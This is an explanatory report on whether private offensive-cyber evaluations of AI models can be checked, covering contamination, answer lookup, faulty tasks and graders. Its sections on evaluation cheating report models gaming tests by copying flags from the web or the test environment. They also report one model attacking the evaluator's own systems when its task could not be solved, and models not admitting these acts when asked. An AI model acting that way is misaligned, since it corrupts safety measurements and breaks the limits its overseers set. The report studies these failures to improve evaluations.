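# Secrecy and Reproducibility in Private Offensive Cyber Evaluations of AI Models

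## What a private cyber evaluation is and what it withholds

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems by finding a weakness in a program, writing code that exploits it, or moving from one machine on a network to the next. In a private evaluation, the testers publish a score and usually some account of the method, but keep the tasks and their solutions to themselves.

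Developers act on these scores. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, every member firm has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Most of the frameworks set thresholds for models that give people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and for models that can carry out a whole attack on their own. A model that reaches a threshold triggers further scrutiny or stronger safeguards.

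Developers run many of the tests themselves and also use contractors such as the security company Irregular. According to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, both OpenAI and Anthropic use its proprietary test suite. Two government bodies do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates frontier models in partnership with American developers.

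Evaluators all face what *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) calls a reproducibility dilemma. If they publish tasks and solutions, later models may be trained on them and reproduce the answers (contamination), or may find the answers on the web during the test (answer lookup). If they publish nothing, outsiders cannot repeat the test or look for its faults. Evaluators also withhold some tasks because a working exploit might help real attackers. People in the field have proposed four ways to handle the dilemma: keeping the tasks private, publishing them, disclosing some of the material, or letting a few trusted outsiders check the evaluation.

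### One task, from prompt to score

Cyber evaluations usually consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which come from hacking contests. The organisers set up a deliberately vulnerable server and hide a string, called the flag, on it. Whoever finds the flag has solved the task.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a public set of 40 contest tasks, and the paper describes one of them, MOTP, in full. The task starts with a prompt of a few lines that states the goal, to capture the flag on a server at a given address, and lists files that hold the source code of a small website with a login page and a one-time password check. A language model alone only produces text, so the evaluator wraps it in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits. In *Cybench*, each reply from the model contains a command. The harness runs the command in a Linux environment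 and adds the output to the memory the model uses to write its next reply. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the limit on rounds.

MOTP has two weaknesses. One file exposes the username and password. Another checks the one-time passwords with a loose comparison operator, which accepts a true/false value in place of the correct code. The local copy of the files contains a dummy flag, so a model has to use both weaknesses to log in to the server and collect the real one. An answer scores 1 if it matches the real flag and 0 otherwise.

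That score leaves out a lot, so Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into guiding questions. In one run on MOTP, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly. It missed the one about which file contained the password bypass but still captured the flag.

A model's output varies between attempts, so evaluators run several and must choose how to combine the results. The mean success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and it can be far higher. A model with an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also describes a measure of the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a model with a 75% success rate, that chance is about 42% at three attempts.

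Evaluators also set a token budget, which caps the text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of one). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning towards the cap, which was 50 million tokens for AISI's set of 71 CTF tasks. The transcript is the full record of an attempt, with every command, result and piece of reasoning.

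### Why AISI wrote its own tasks

The drawback of a task like MOTP is that its solution has been published. Contest players like to post write-ups of what they solved, and in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) describes the challenges and solutions as effectively leaked. AISI commissioned its first custom CTF tasks before it adapted any public ones, partly because of these leaks and partly because it believed it had a better idea than contest organisers of the risks it wanted to model.

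Custom tasks lack the ready-made human baseline that a contest task gets from the hundreds of people who may attempt it. In *Cybench*, the first human team to solve each task took between 2 minutes and 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times predicted difficulty well for the models of 2024. Without guidance, none of them solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. AISI had to find people to attempt its custom tasks and see how far they got. It later adapted public tasks as well, partly for their baselines.

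AISI (2024) reported that models did about as well on its private tasks as on public ones, and took this as a sign that leaked solutions did not explain the scores. Outsiders had to trust this comparison. Zhang and colleagues pointed out the same year that neither AISI's nor OpenAI's CTF tasks were open, so other parties could not readily run them.

### From a single flag to a network

CTF tasks have limits that secrecy does not fix. According to Ghanem, most involve only Linux servers, the network is a handful of machines that can all reach one another, and hardly any include a defender who watches for intruders. AISI therefore moved most of its custom work to cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain many steps and may have to backtrack.

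AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The evaluator gives the model initial access to the network, and the model then repeatedly issues commands and reads the results. The record of this work soon becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. An attempt ends when the model completes the takeover or uses up its budget of 100 million tokens.

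The score is the number of steps completed, so a model that gets stuck after step 16 of 32 still earns half. The choice of summary figure therefore matters even more than for a CTF task. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model finished the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, which is 30% by mean success, 69% by steps and 100% by pass@10.

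### Five things an evaluator can withhold

"Private" normally refers to the tasks and their solutions. In practice, an evaluator makes five separate decisions about what to withhold, and each one prevents outsiders from checking a different part of the evaluation.

Without seeing the tasks, outsiders cannot judge whether a test measures the skill the evaluator names. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governments and their institutes, advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where they can. A description of the method only partly substitutes for that inspection. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company turns real incidents into attack trees and builds new environments around them, with simulated employees and recorded meetings that may mention a password. The company keeps the scenarios private to avoid contamination,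 so readers can assess the design but cannot check whether a scenario contains an accidental shortcut.

An evaluator can publish its tasks but withhold the solutions, which leaves outsiders without proof that the tasks can be solved. Anthropic warns that when a capable model scores zero over many attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task. Zhang and colleagues included a working solution with every task in *Cybench* to show that each could be solved. When Irregular announced its scenario suite, it reported that no model it had tested had solved any of it. The scenarios could be very hard or faulty, and only someone with the solutions can tell which.

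The harness and its settings can greatly change a score. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets substantially raised performance in cybersecurity, so a low score may only mean that the model ran out of budget. The same harness change can also help one model and hurt another. In *Cybench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with web search and a fuller terminal than with the standard harness, while GPT-4o did worse. If the evaluator does not publish the settings, outsiders cannot separate the model's ability from the conditions of the test.

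Transcripts are the only evidence of how a model got its score. A model scores 1 whether it worked for the flag or copied it from someone's write-up. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) makes this point about success counts in general, and cites a 2025 review by Happe and Cito, which found that researchers publish little besides success counts for most prototypes in the field. Readers also need transcripts to interpret failures, because a 0 can mean that the model lacked the skill, that it refused, or that the server crashed.

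The last item is the model, since evaluators often test a version that the public cannot use, such as an early checkpoint or one without safeguards. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues report results for the newer one. Outsiders who test the public version of a model may be measuring something else. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a test of how well models can analyse compiled programs, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused so often on safety grounds that the researchers could grade only 181 of 262 instances. In other cases, outsiders can get the model but not the test. AISI and CAISI jointly ran Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones, a range that AISI still keeps private. As TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, Moonshot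 later released the model's weights, so anyone with the hardware can now run it.

Evaluators can combine these decisions in any way. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* withholds its private source code, exploit instructions, patches and transcripts, but releases anonymised tables of outcomes and the scripts that analyse them. Readers can recompute every average and catch arithmetic errors, but they can't produce new outcomes to compare with the published ones.

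### Re-running, replication and comparability

Official documents call for reproducibility, but how to achieve it is not yet settled. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, says that consistent practices to support reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

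People use "reproducibility" to mean at least three things. Re-running means repeating a test with the same tasks, model and settings to see whether the score is the same. Replication means testing the same claim independently, with other tasks or by another evaluator. Comparability means that evaluators obtained two scores under conditions similar enough for the difference between them to be meaningful.

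Suppose a company tests its model on 50 private web-hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and reports that 60% of attempts succeed. It sells access to the exact model it tested and describes the tasks as typical of professional contests, but it does not publish the tasks, the harness or the token budget. Outsiders cannot re-run this test. They also cannot compare the 60% with the 45% that a rival reports on its own private tasks, because the gap could come from the models, the tasks or the budgets. But they can try to replicate the claim by writing 50 new tasks of professional standard, running the model on them, and seeing whether it solves more than half.

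If they get 58%, the company's claim has real support from tasks that the model cannot have seen before. A result of 35% would be much harder to interpret. The new tasks might be harder, the outsiders' harness might be weaker, or the company's figure might be inflated, and nobody outside the company can tell which without the original tasks. Replication alone is therefore better at confirming a private score than at finding out what is wrong with it.

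If the company publishes the tasks, the solutions, the harness and the budget, anyone can re-run the test, although the result may not be exactly 60%. If each of the 250 attempts had an independent 60% chance of success, the scores from repeated runs would have a standard deviation of about three percentage points from luck alone. Even with everything published, scores for different models may not be comparable. If the rival runs its own model on the same tasks with ten times the token budget, the two scores do not show which model is better.

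NAAIMES advises evaluators to score all outputs by the same criteria, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets across a wide range. Neither approach helps once the tasks are published, because the company's next model may have trained on the solutions, in which case the same 50 tasks would no longer measure the same thing.

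## The case for private tasks: published ones stop measuring skill

Evaluators who keep their tasks private generally distrust scores on published ones. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* cites contamination, since a model that appears to be reasoning may only be matching a remembered pattern. Irregular therefore has security experts write what it calls Atomic Tasks, self-contained exercises that each test one basic skill, such as analysing a cipher or taking apart a network protocol. The experts try to avoid any overlap with public challenge sets, and the company keeps the designs private. It considers its own results a "complementary and often cleaner signal" alongside those from public benchmarks.

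Google DeepMind took the same view in March 2025. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) decided against existing public evaluations because a model might have trained on them. They worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges, starting from basic security concepts rather than old contest tasks. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50, including both trivial challenges, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not carry out a whole attack or give much help with a serious one.

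Conclusions about a model's skill depend on low scores meaning that the model lacks the skill and high scores meaning that it has it. Once a task's solutions have leaked, a model can score high without having the skill.

### How a leaked solution raises a score

A solution can reach a model through its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Developers may scrape the benchmark's files from a code repository, or scrape blog posts and write-ups that preserve the structure of a problem. They may also fine-tune a model on similar questions and answers, or deliberately include test items to climb a leaderboard. Most of this requires no bad intent. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and derived datasets, so a developer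 who filters out the original can still train on a copy. Changing a challenge's flag prevents a model from reciting the old one, but the model can still use an exploit it remembers.

Models can also look up answers online. CAISI points out that this can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model and so cannot have been in its training data. Cutting off internet access prevents most lookup but doesn't stop models from recalling answers they memorized in training. Lookup can have a large effect outside cybersecurity too. CAISI's *Background* cites the evaluator Scale AI, which caught models searching for benchmark answers and found that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%.

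A simple formula covers both routes. Let p be the share of tasks the model can really solve, c the share of tasks whose solutions have leaked, and r the model's success rate on those leaked tasks. Then

score = (1 − c)p + c·r

Suppose a model can solve 10% of tasks through skill alone, but the solutions to a fifth of the tasks have leaked, and it solves 80% of those. It earns 8 percentage points from the clean tasks (0.8 × 10%) and 16 from the leaked ones (0.2 × 80%), for a score of 24%, more than double what it would earn through skill alone.

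The inflation is the score minus p, or c(r − p). With the same leak, a model that can solve half the tasks without it gains only 6 points, because it would have solved many of the leaked tasks anyway. A model can also solve a leaked task that it does not remember, so r should not fall below p. Since r cannot exceed 1, the inflation is at most c(1 − p), which for this leak is one point for a model with a true rate of 95%.

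Leaks therefore matter most on hard tasks that models rarely solve, which are also the tasks that would show a model crossing a safety threshold. Leaks can also distort a trend. If one model scores 10% before any solutions leak, and its successor trained on a fifth of the solutions but could solve 20% of the tasks without them, the successor scores 32%, so skill appears to have tripled when it only doubled.

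The formula assumes that leaked tasks are as hard as the others. They are probably easier than average, because contest players write up the tasks they solved, and if so the true inflation is somewhat smaller. A bigger problem is that outsiders rarely know c or r, so researchers have had to estimate the effect from the scores themselves.

### Old contest tasks against live ones

One way to estimate how much publication inflates scores is to give the same model old tasks and new ones. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) took its new tasks from live hacking contests, where no solutions are public yet, and its old ones from NYU CTF Bench, a public set drawn from contests held between 2017 and 2023. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two harnesses, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and entered the six combinations in five online contests in July and August 2025. Each combination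 had up to three attempts per task, with a budget of about $3 per attempt.

All six shared one team account. A program between them and the contest server kept a separate record for each and forwarded only the first correct flag for any task. None could see what the others had solved, and the arrangement barely affected the human rankings.

On average, the six combinations solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. Each combination's solve rate was at least twice as high on the old tasks. GPT-4.1 in D-CIPHER had the largest proportional drop, from 14.4% to 5.1%. The live percentages fit a pool of 176 tasks, so 5.1% would be nine solves.

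Contamination could easily explain the gap. All three models had training data that ran into 2024 or later, after the last of the old contests, and many of the old tasks have public write-ups. If the models' success rate was also 6.3% on old tasks that hadn't leaked, and 80% on those that had, leaks in about one old task in nine would be enough to produce 14.4%.

The gap could also appear without any leaks if the live tasks were harder. Lee and colleagues checked this using event weights from CTFtime, a contest-tracking site that bases them on participation, results and a community vote. The live contests averaged 39.6 and the old ones 31.6, which Lee and colleagues consider broadly comparable. But two of the live contests had weights of 55 and 69, while the other three were around 25. A weight also describes a whole event, so it is weak evidence of how hard the individual tasks are. Lee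 and colleagues accept that they cannot separate difficulty from contamination, and describe their analysis as suggestive.

Lee and colleagues also kept the old tasks but changed the prompt. They told GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in D-CIPHER, not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task and to rely only on their own reasoning. Solves fell from 49 of 360 (13.6%) to 35 of 360 (9.7%), a drop nearly half the size of the gap between old and live tasks for the same two models in the same harness. The researchers infer that a significant part of the original score probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

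This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prompt cannot make a model forget. A model cannot reliably separate what it learned from a write-up of this task from what it learned about ciphers in general. If it still uses the write-up, the drop understates contamination. If it avoids using general knowledge that the test is supposed to measure, the drop overstates contamination. The experiment covered only the old tasks. Running the same prompt on live tasks would have helped, since a similar drop there could not come from ignoring write-ups. The drop could also be due to chance, since a difference this large would arise about one time in ten if we treat the two results as independent samples. A task-by-task comparison might be more sensitive.

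The models are also old, and their success rates of 5% to 20% fall in the range where the formula allows the most inflation. A much stronger model might show a far smaller gap on the same tasks. The ranking was the same on the old public tasks and the live ones, with GPT-4.1 first, Gemini second and Claude third. *CTFusion* therefore gives fairly good reason to doubt the level of a public score, but much less reason to doubt a ranking. However, the level matters more to a developer that has to decide whether a model has become dangerously skilled.

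### Models that look up the answer

Lookup is easier to study than memory because searches and downloads appear in the transcript. Lee and colleagues built a version of D-CIPHER with web search and ran it on the old tasks. Its success rate was 24.07%, compared with 12.59% without the web. If both figures cover three models on 180 tasks, the difference is 62 solves. They counted 71 cases of lookup in the transcripts. The model copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and followed a write-up in the other 8. In one case, it installed the benchmark's own Python package, which contains every flag in the set, and printed the one it needed.

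Their prompt encouraged this by instructing the model to start with a web search, and the example plan for one category of task suggested researching "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues defend the design by noting that human contestants also begin by searching. That is partly fair, but a contestant in a live event will not find a write-up of the task at hand. The result is a better measure of how much there is to find than of how often models search on their own.

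In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on a search of CAISI's past test transcripts that used an AI tool to flag suspicious cases and people to confirm them. On Cybench, they found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a task with an answer from the web, and one for OpenAI's earlier model o3. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a write-up, searched it for the letters that start the contest's flags, and submitted what it found. Such successes made up 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts, which Hamin and Edelman call a lower bound because their tool may have missed cases.

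CAISI groups these cases under "solution contamination", a term that also covers answers left in the test environment. For example, its testers accidentally included a Cybench flag in a configuration file, and models found it. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the agency had never told models not to look up flags or walkthroughs on Cybench. It has since added rules to its prompts and, in cyber tests, limited internet access to installing software packages and visiting approved sites.

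Newer models with better search tools look up answers far more often. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models from seven developers 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, along with tools to search and read the web. They counted two behaviors as cheating: looking up answers on the web and trying to read the flag from the model's own test environment. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without any sign of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating.

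Part of the difference from CAISI's 0.3% comes from how the two groups counted. CAISI divided by all transcripts, which would make the Dreadnode figure about 15%. CAISI also counted only solves that resulted from cheating, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the model tried to cheat, even if the attempt did not produce the flag. But 15% is still fifty times 0.3%, and the differences in counting are unlikely to explain all of that gap.

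Results from Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that cheating inflated scores less than they claim. They attribute the whole 15-point gap between the two rates to cheating, and say it inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, since only 2 of the model's 10 passes were clean. But when they added an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, GPT-5.4 passed 11 tasks, 9 of them cleanly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, 8 of them clean, to 20 passes, all clean. Both models had been looking up answers to tasks that they could mostly solve. Each model made only one run through the tasks per prompt, so small differences mean little, but total clean passes also rose, from 132 to 174.

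A better estimate of the inflation is the difference between the original 41.5% and the clean rate under the strictest prompt, which included a threat of automatic failure. That clean rate was 34.4% (174 of 506 runs), so the difference is about 7 points. In the formula, p was already high on many of the tasks whose answers the models looked up, so r − p was small.

Even in the clean passes, which show no trace of a search, the model may have remembered the solution, because the tasks come from contests held between 2022 and 2024. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* explains that the available tests for memorised material look for statistical signs across a whole benchmark, so they cannot show whether a model remembered any particular solution.

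Even under the strictest prompt against cheating, eight models had passes that involved it, and the attempts shifted from web searches towards probing the test environment. Kouremetis and colleagues consider such prompts a low-effort first step and describe the gold standard as testing on unreleased challenges in an isolated environment without internet access.

AISI has seen the same behaviour in its own cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that searching the internet for solutions was a common method. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a score, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in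 its published results.

Perhaps the best practical argument for private tasks is that a model can search the internet for documentation and techniques without finding a published solution. Evaluators can't count on models to obey a rule against searching, and a test without internet access may be unrealistic, since human hackers look things up constantly.

Even when a task is private, a model can take a shortcut that needs no leaked solution if the evaluator made a mistake in setting up or scoring the task. CAISI uses an internal version of CVE-Bench that includes some private tasks. The test requires a model to exploit a specified, known vulnerability, but in 4.8% of the transcripts, a model succeeded by crashing the target server with a generic attack instead. That is sixteen times the rate at which CAISI found that models successfully looked up solutions on Cybench.

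### Training for the test

A published benchmark can lose its value even if no model sees a solution, because anyone can practise on it. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in July 2026 (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. He said the company had concluded by the end of 2025 that such benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless".

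The claim comes from a firm that sells AI-driven security testing, and the article includes no scores or benchmark names. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the human experts. Still, the claim is plausible, and the mechanism differs from a leak. A team that can see the tasks can train a model on similar ones and tune the harness to suit them. The agent then does better on that kind of task, perhaps without becoming much better at attacking a real network. Private tasks make this harder because the team has nothing specific to practise on.

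Irregular's own figures suggest that public benchmarks still measure some skill. Top scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the increase in the second half of 2025. (Some of the older scores include a downward correction for contamination.) On Irregular's private tasks, success in the hardest tier was near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Memorizing Cybench solutions should not have raised the private scores, which rose at about the same time, so Cybench seems to have measured a real change. By the formula, if a fifth of the Cybench solutions had leaked and the best model remembered all of them, the leak would account for less than five of the 82 points.

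The private figures also have weaknesses. Irregular averaged over different models at each date and changed the harness over time. It attributes the jump to a combination of better models, training data and tools, but outsiders cannot check how much each contributed.

Secrecy does not keep a test hard either. Kouremetis and colleagues note that by early 2026 Anthropic was reporting scores near 100% on Cybench and calling it saturated. If every strong model passes a test, evaluators cannot use it to distinguish those models, whether or not its solutions have leaked. After the jump in its hardest tier, Irregular will also have to keep writing harder tasks.

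## The case for open tasks: outsiders find errors that evaluators miss

A new private task has no leaked solution, but it can still be faulty. The server may not start, the grader may reject a working exploit, or the flag may sit in a file that any model will open. People who favour open tasks argue roughly as follows:

1. Tests of AI models contain faults, often enough to change the scores.
2. The people who build a test have limited time to look for its faults, and sometimes little reason to.
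3. Outsiders find faults that the builders missed, provided they can see the tasks and the records of what models did.
4. A score from a test that no outsider has seen therefore deserves less weight than the same score from a test that many people have inspected.

### How often tests are wrong

*CTFusion*, the study that found higher scores on old contest tasks than on live ones, also reports faults in 21 of the 210 tasks (10%) in NYU CTF Bench, the source of its old tasks. Nine lacked the files needed to build their servers. Seven pointed to internal networks or web addresses that outsiders could not reach. Five were missing essential files, so nobody could solve them. Another five looked odd, with fake flags or error messages, but Lee and colleagues left them alone because they decided that the contest authors had probably intended this.

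The researchers repaired about half of the 21. They write that they fixed five of the seven tasks with unreachable addresses, but they name only four, and their table also shows four. Readers can catch this mistake because the paper lists every task. Even the repaired tasks seem not to have counted towards the scores, because the researchers evaluated 180 tasks, the number left after removing all 26 and another four used in development.

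An unsolvable task lowers every model's score. If 10% of tasks are unsolvable, a model that can solve half of the others scores 45% instead of 50%. This error is small, but unlike a leak, it makes a model look safer than it is. It matters more if the unsolvable tasks are mostly among the hardest, which count most towards safety thresholds.

Grading programs can fail too. CVE-Bench is an open set of 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) describes several targets on which the grading program returned a server error and the harness recorded a failed attack. Bulanek runs a security company and was evaluating an agent at the time, so he had an interest in blaming the grader for the agent's zeros. But the grader is public, so anyone can run it to check his claim.

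Other faults raise scores. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* covers 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 tasks from four open CTF sets. Two language models read each transcript and judged whether the tested model had really attacked the target before the flag appeared. They judged that it had for 62% to 87% of the captured flags, depending on the set. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. It also changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new orders (1 would mean no change).

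Some of the remaining flags were deserved. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and in 115 of those, human reviewers concluded that the model had worked it out. Security researchers also rejudged 92 runs without seeing the first verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine, but only 86.7% of the verdicts that the model had shown no exploit. The true share of undeserved flags is therefore probably somewhat lower than the headline range implies.

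The largest audits have examined tests unrelated to hacking. In SWE-bench Verified, a public test, models fix real bugs in software projects, and a grader runs test cases on the result. OpenAI audited it in February 2026, examining 138 of its 500 problems, which it picked because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those 138 problems had test cases that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not examine the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find test cases that accept wrong solutions, since models tend to pass problems with that fault.

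The research organisation Epoch AI built and runs FrontierMath, a largely private set of hard mathematics problems. In June 2026, Epoch issued a correction (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*) that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch had launched the hardest tier eleven months earlier, and anyone who quoted a score from that tier in the meantime was relying on problems they could not inspect.

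### Why builders miss their own mistakes

CAISI explains that reading every transcript by hand takes too long and that spot checks can miss rare events. AISI adds that fast release schedules may leave outside evaluators too little time to verify their results.

CAISI found faults in its own instructions after it built an AI tool to help with the reading. For CVE-Bench, it had told models not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although its staff thought downloading the program's source code was reasonable. It had also forgotten to tell models that they must use the specified vulnerability. With instructions like these, a model that ignores an instruction can outscore an equally skilled model that obeys it.

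The importance of motive is less clear. A developer that wants to release a model has little reason to investigate a reassuring score of zero, and a company that sells evaluations has little reason to publicize a flaw in one. Yet Epoch openly corrected its own test, and OpenAI published an audit of a benchmark it had helped create in 2024.

OpenAI did, however, examine the problems that models were failing, and finding faults in those problems makes the models look better. Bulanek also began with results that looked bad for the agent he was testing. People seem to check the results they dislike. A developer, its competitors and its critics will dislike different results, so a test they can all inspect gets checked for different kinds of faults. When only the builder can inspect a test, faults that favor the builder are the most likely to go unnoticed.

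### What outsiders have found

SWE-bench shows the value of published records. Each problem is a bug that a software project later fixed, so a copy of the project's full history can contain the answer. Once people discovered that agents could read the answer there, they needed to know how much this had affected past scores. According to CAISI, the benchmark's maintainers host records of the runs that teams submit to the leaderboard, which allowed community members to check.

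Without those records, they would have had to rerun every agent, which is not always possible. Lee and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of one of their experiments because the original model had been retired.

The same weakness affects a related test, SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding company Cursor. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix, instead of working one out, in 63% of the problems it solved. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access.

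CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a setting, and CAISI noticed the difference only when it read transcripts that the others had posted. Until then, readers might have attributed differences in scores to the models when they came partly from internet access.

Outsiders can also correct an open test when they use it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. One of them was CyberGym, an open set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities for which a model has to write code that causes a crash. Epoch found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, so it treated 95% as the maximum score. It suspected the true maximum was lower still, because the prompt does not make clear that the model must use the specified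 vulnerability. Epoch also included a private web-hacking test from the security company XBOW, but it read those scores off a chart and could not confirm further details with the company, so it had no basis for a similar correction.

Other evaluators can also adopt repairs made to an open test. ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* lists the CVE-Bench team's fixes and says that subtler problems may emerge as agents improve. CAISI, which had caught models winning by crashing the target server, was working to adopt the new version's protections.

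Publishing a test lets outsiders find its faults, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. NYU CTF Bench had been public since 2024, and developers had cited results on it, but Lee and colleagues still found many faults in it. The faults in SWE-bench Verified remained through about a year and a half of heavy use before OpenAI audited it. Looking for faults is tedious work that may earn outsiders little credit.

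### What evaluators find in their own tests

Private evaluators can reply that they review their own work. The July 2026 analysis in which AISI found every model trying to cheat is a detailed example. AISI built an AI monitor that reads everything a model wrote and did during an attempt and flags any action that breaks the rules or falls outside the task's scope. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and compared its results with cases people had identified by hand.

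AISI examined 475 runs per model. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of attempted violations, at 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. AISI saw no clear trend between a model's capability and its rate of attempted violations. Asking the models about their behaviour did not help much, because they did not reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

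This is good evidence that a private evaluator can examine its own results closely. AISI staff could also read the raw reasoning of some models, including Mythos Preview, which the public rarely gets to see. An outsider with full access to an open test but only ordinary access to the model would have had less evidence to work with.

The same analysis describes a task that AISI had accidentally misconfigured, so that no model could solve it. The model under test kept trying, and eventually wrote code and ran it on an external service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. AISI does not say whether its staff already knew about the fault. A model that gave up would have triggered no alert, and its score of zero would have looked the same as a zero on a working task.

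AISI says that no model has cheated successfully in its published results, but it makes no similar statement about broken tasks that lower a score. The test of the monitor used violations that people had already recognised, so it cannot show how often the monitor misses kinds that nobody has thought of. AISI acknowledges that its rates are lower bounds.

Readers cannot judge the borderline cases either. Models often described a forbidden action as allowed, and AISI suggests that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. CAISI's trouble with its own instructions makes that plausible, but readers would need to see AISI's rules to tell whether they were clear.

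How much readers should discount a score on private tasks depends on what the evaluator has checked. Suppose a company reports that a model solved 60% of a private CTF set, and nothing suggests that the set is better or worse than the four open ones in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*. If 62% to 87% of the flags came from demonstrated attacks, the model solved between 37% and 52% of the tasks that way. That range is wide, but it still rules out a model with no skill, and broken tasks would raise the estimate of the model's skill. An evaluator that reviews its transcripts as AISI does can justify a narrower range, although readers have to trust its account of the review.

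### An open test of a closed model

Outsiders cannot rerun even a fully open test on a model they cannot access. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model receives the vulnerable source code and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. The grader checks for 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the faulty line to running code of the attacker's choice. Lee and Brumley published the code, the test environments and the transcripts of all the publicly available models. They also fixed the date of every software component so that others can rebuild the same environments later.

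Readers can use this material to investigate doubts about the paper. For example, Lee and Brumley describe the check for code execution in two ways. In one passage, the exploit must rename the program's main thread to a random string, and in another it must print a random name. Readers can find out which is right from the grader's code.

Their explanation of one result is also open to question. When they added coaching messages during attempts, the number of bugs on which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the faulty code fell from 40 to 29. They conclude that coaching hurt the model, but they also report that failed calls to the model, which ended attempts early, roughly tripled. Readers can use the transcripts to count how many of the lost bugs were due to those failures.

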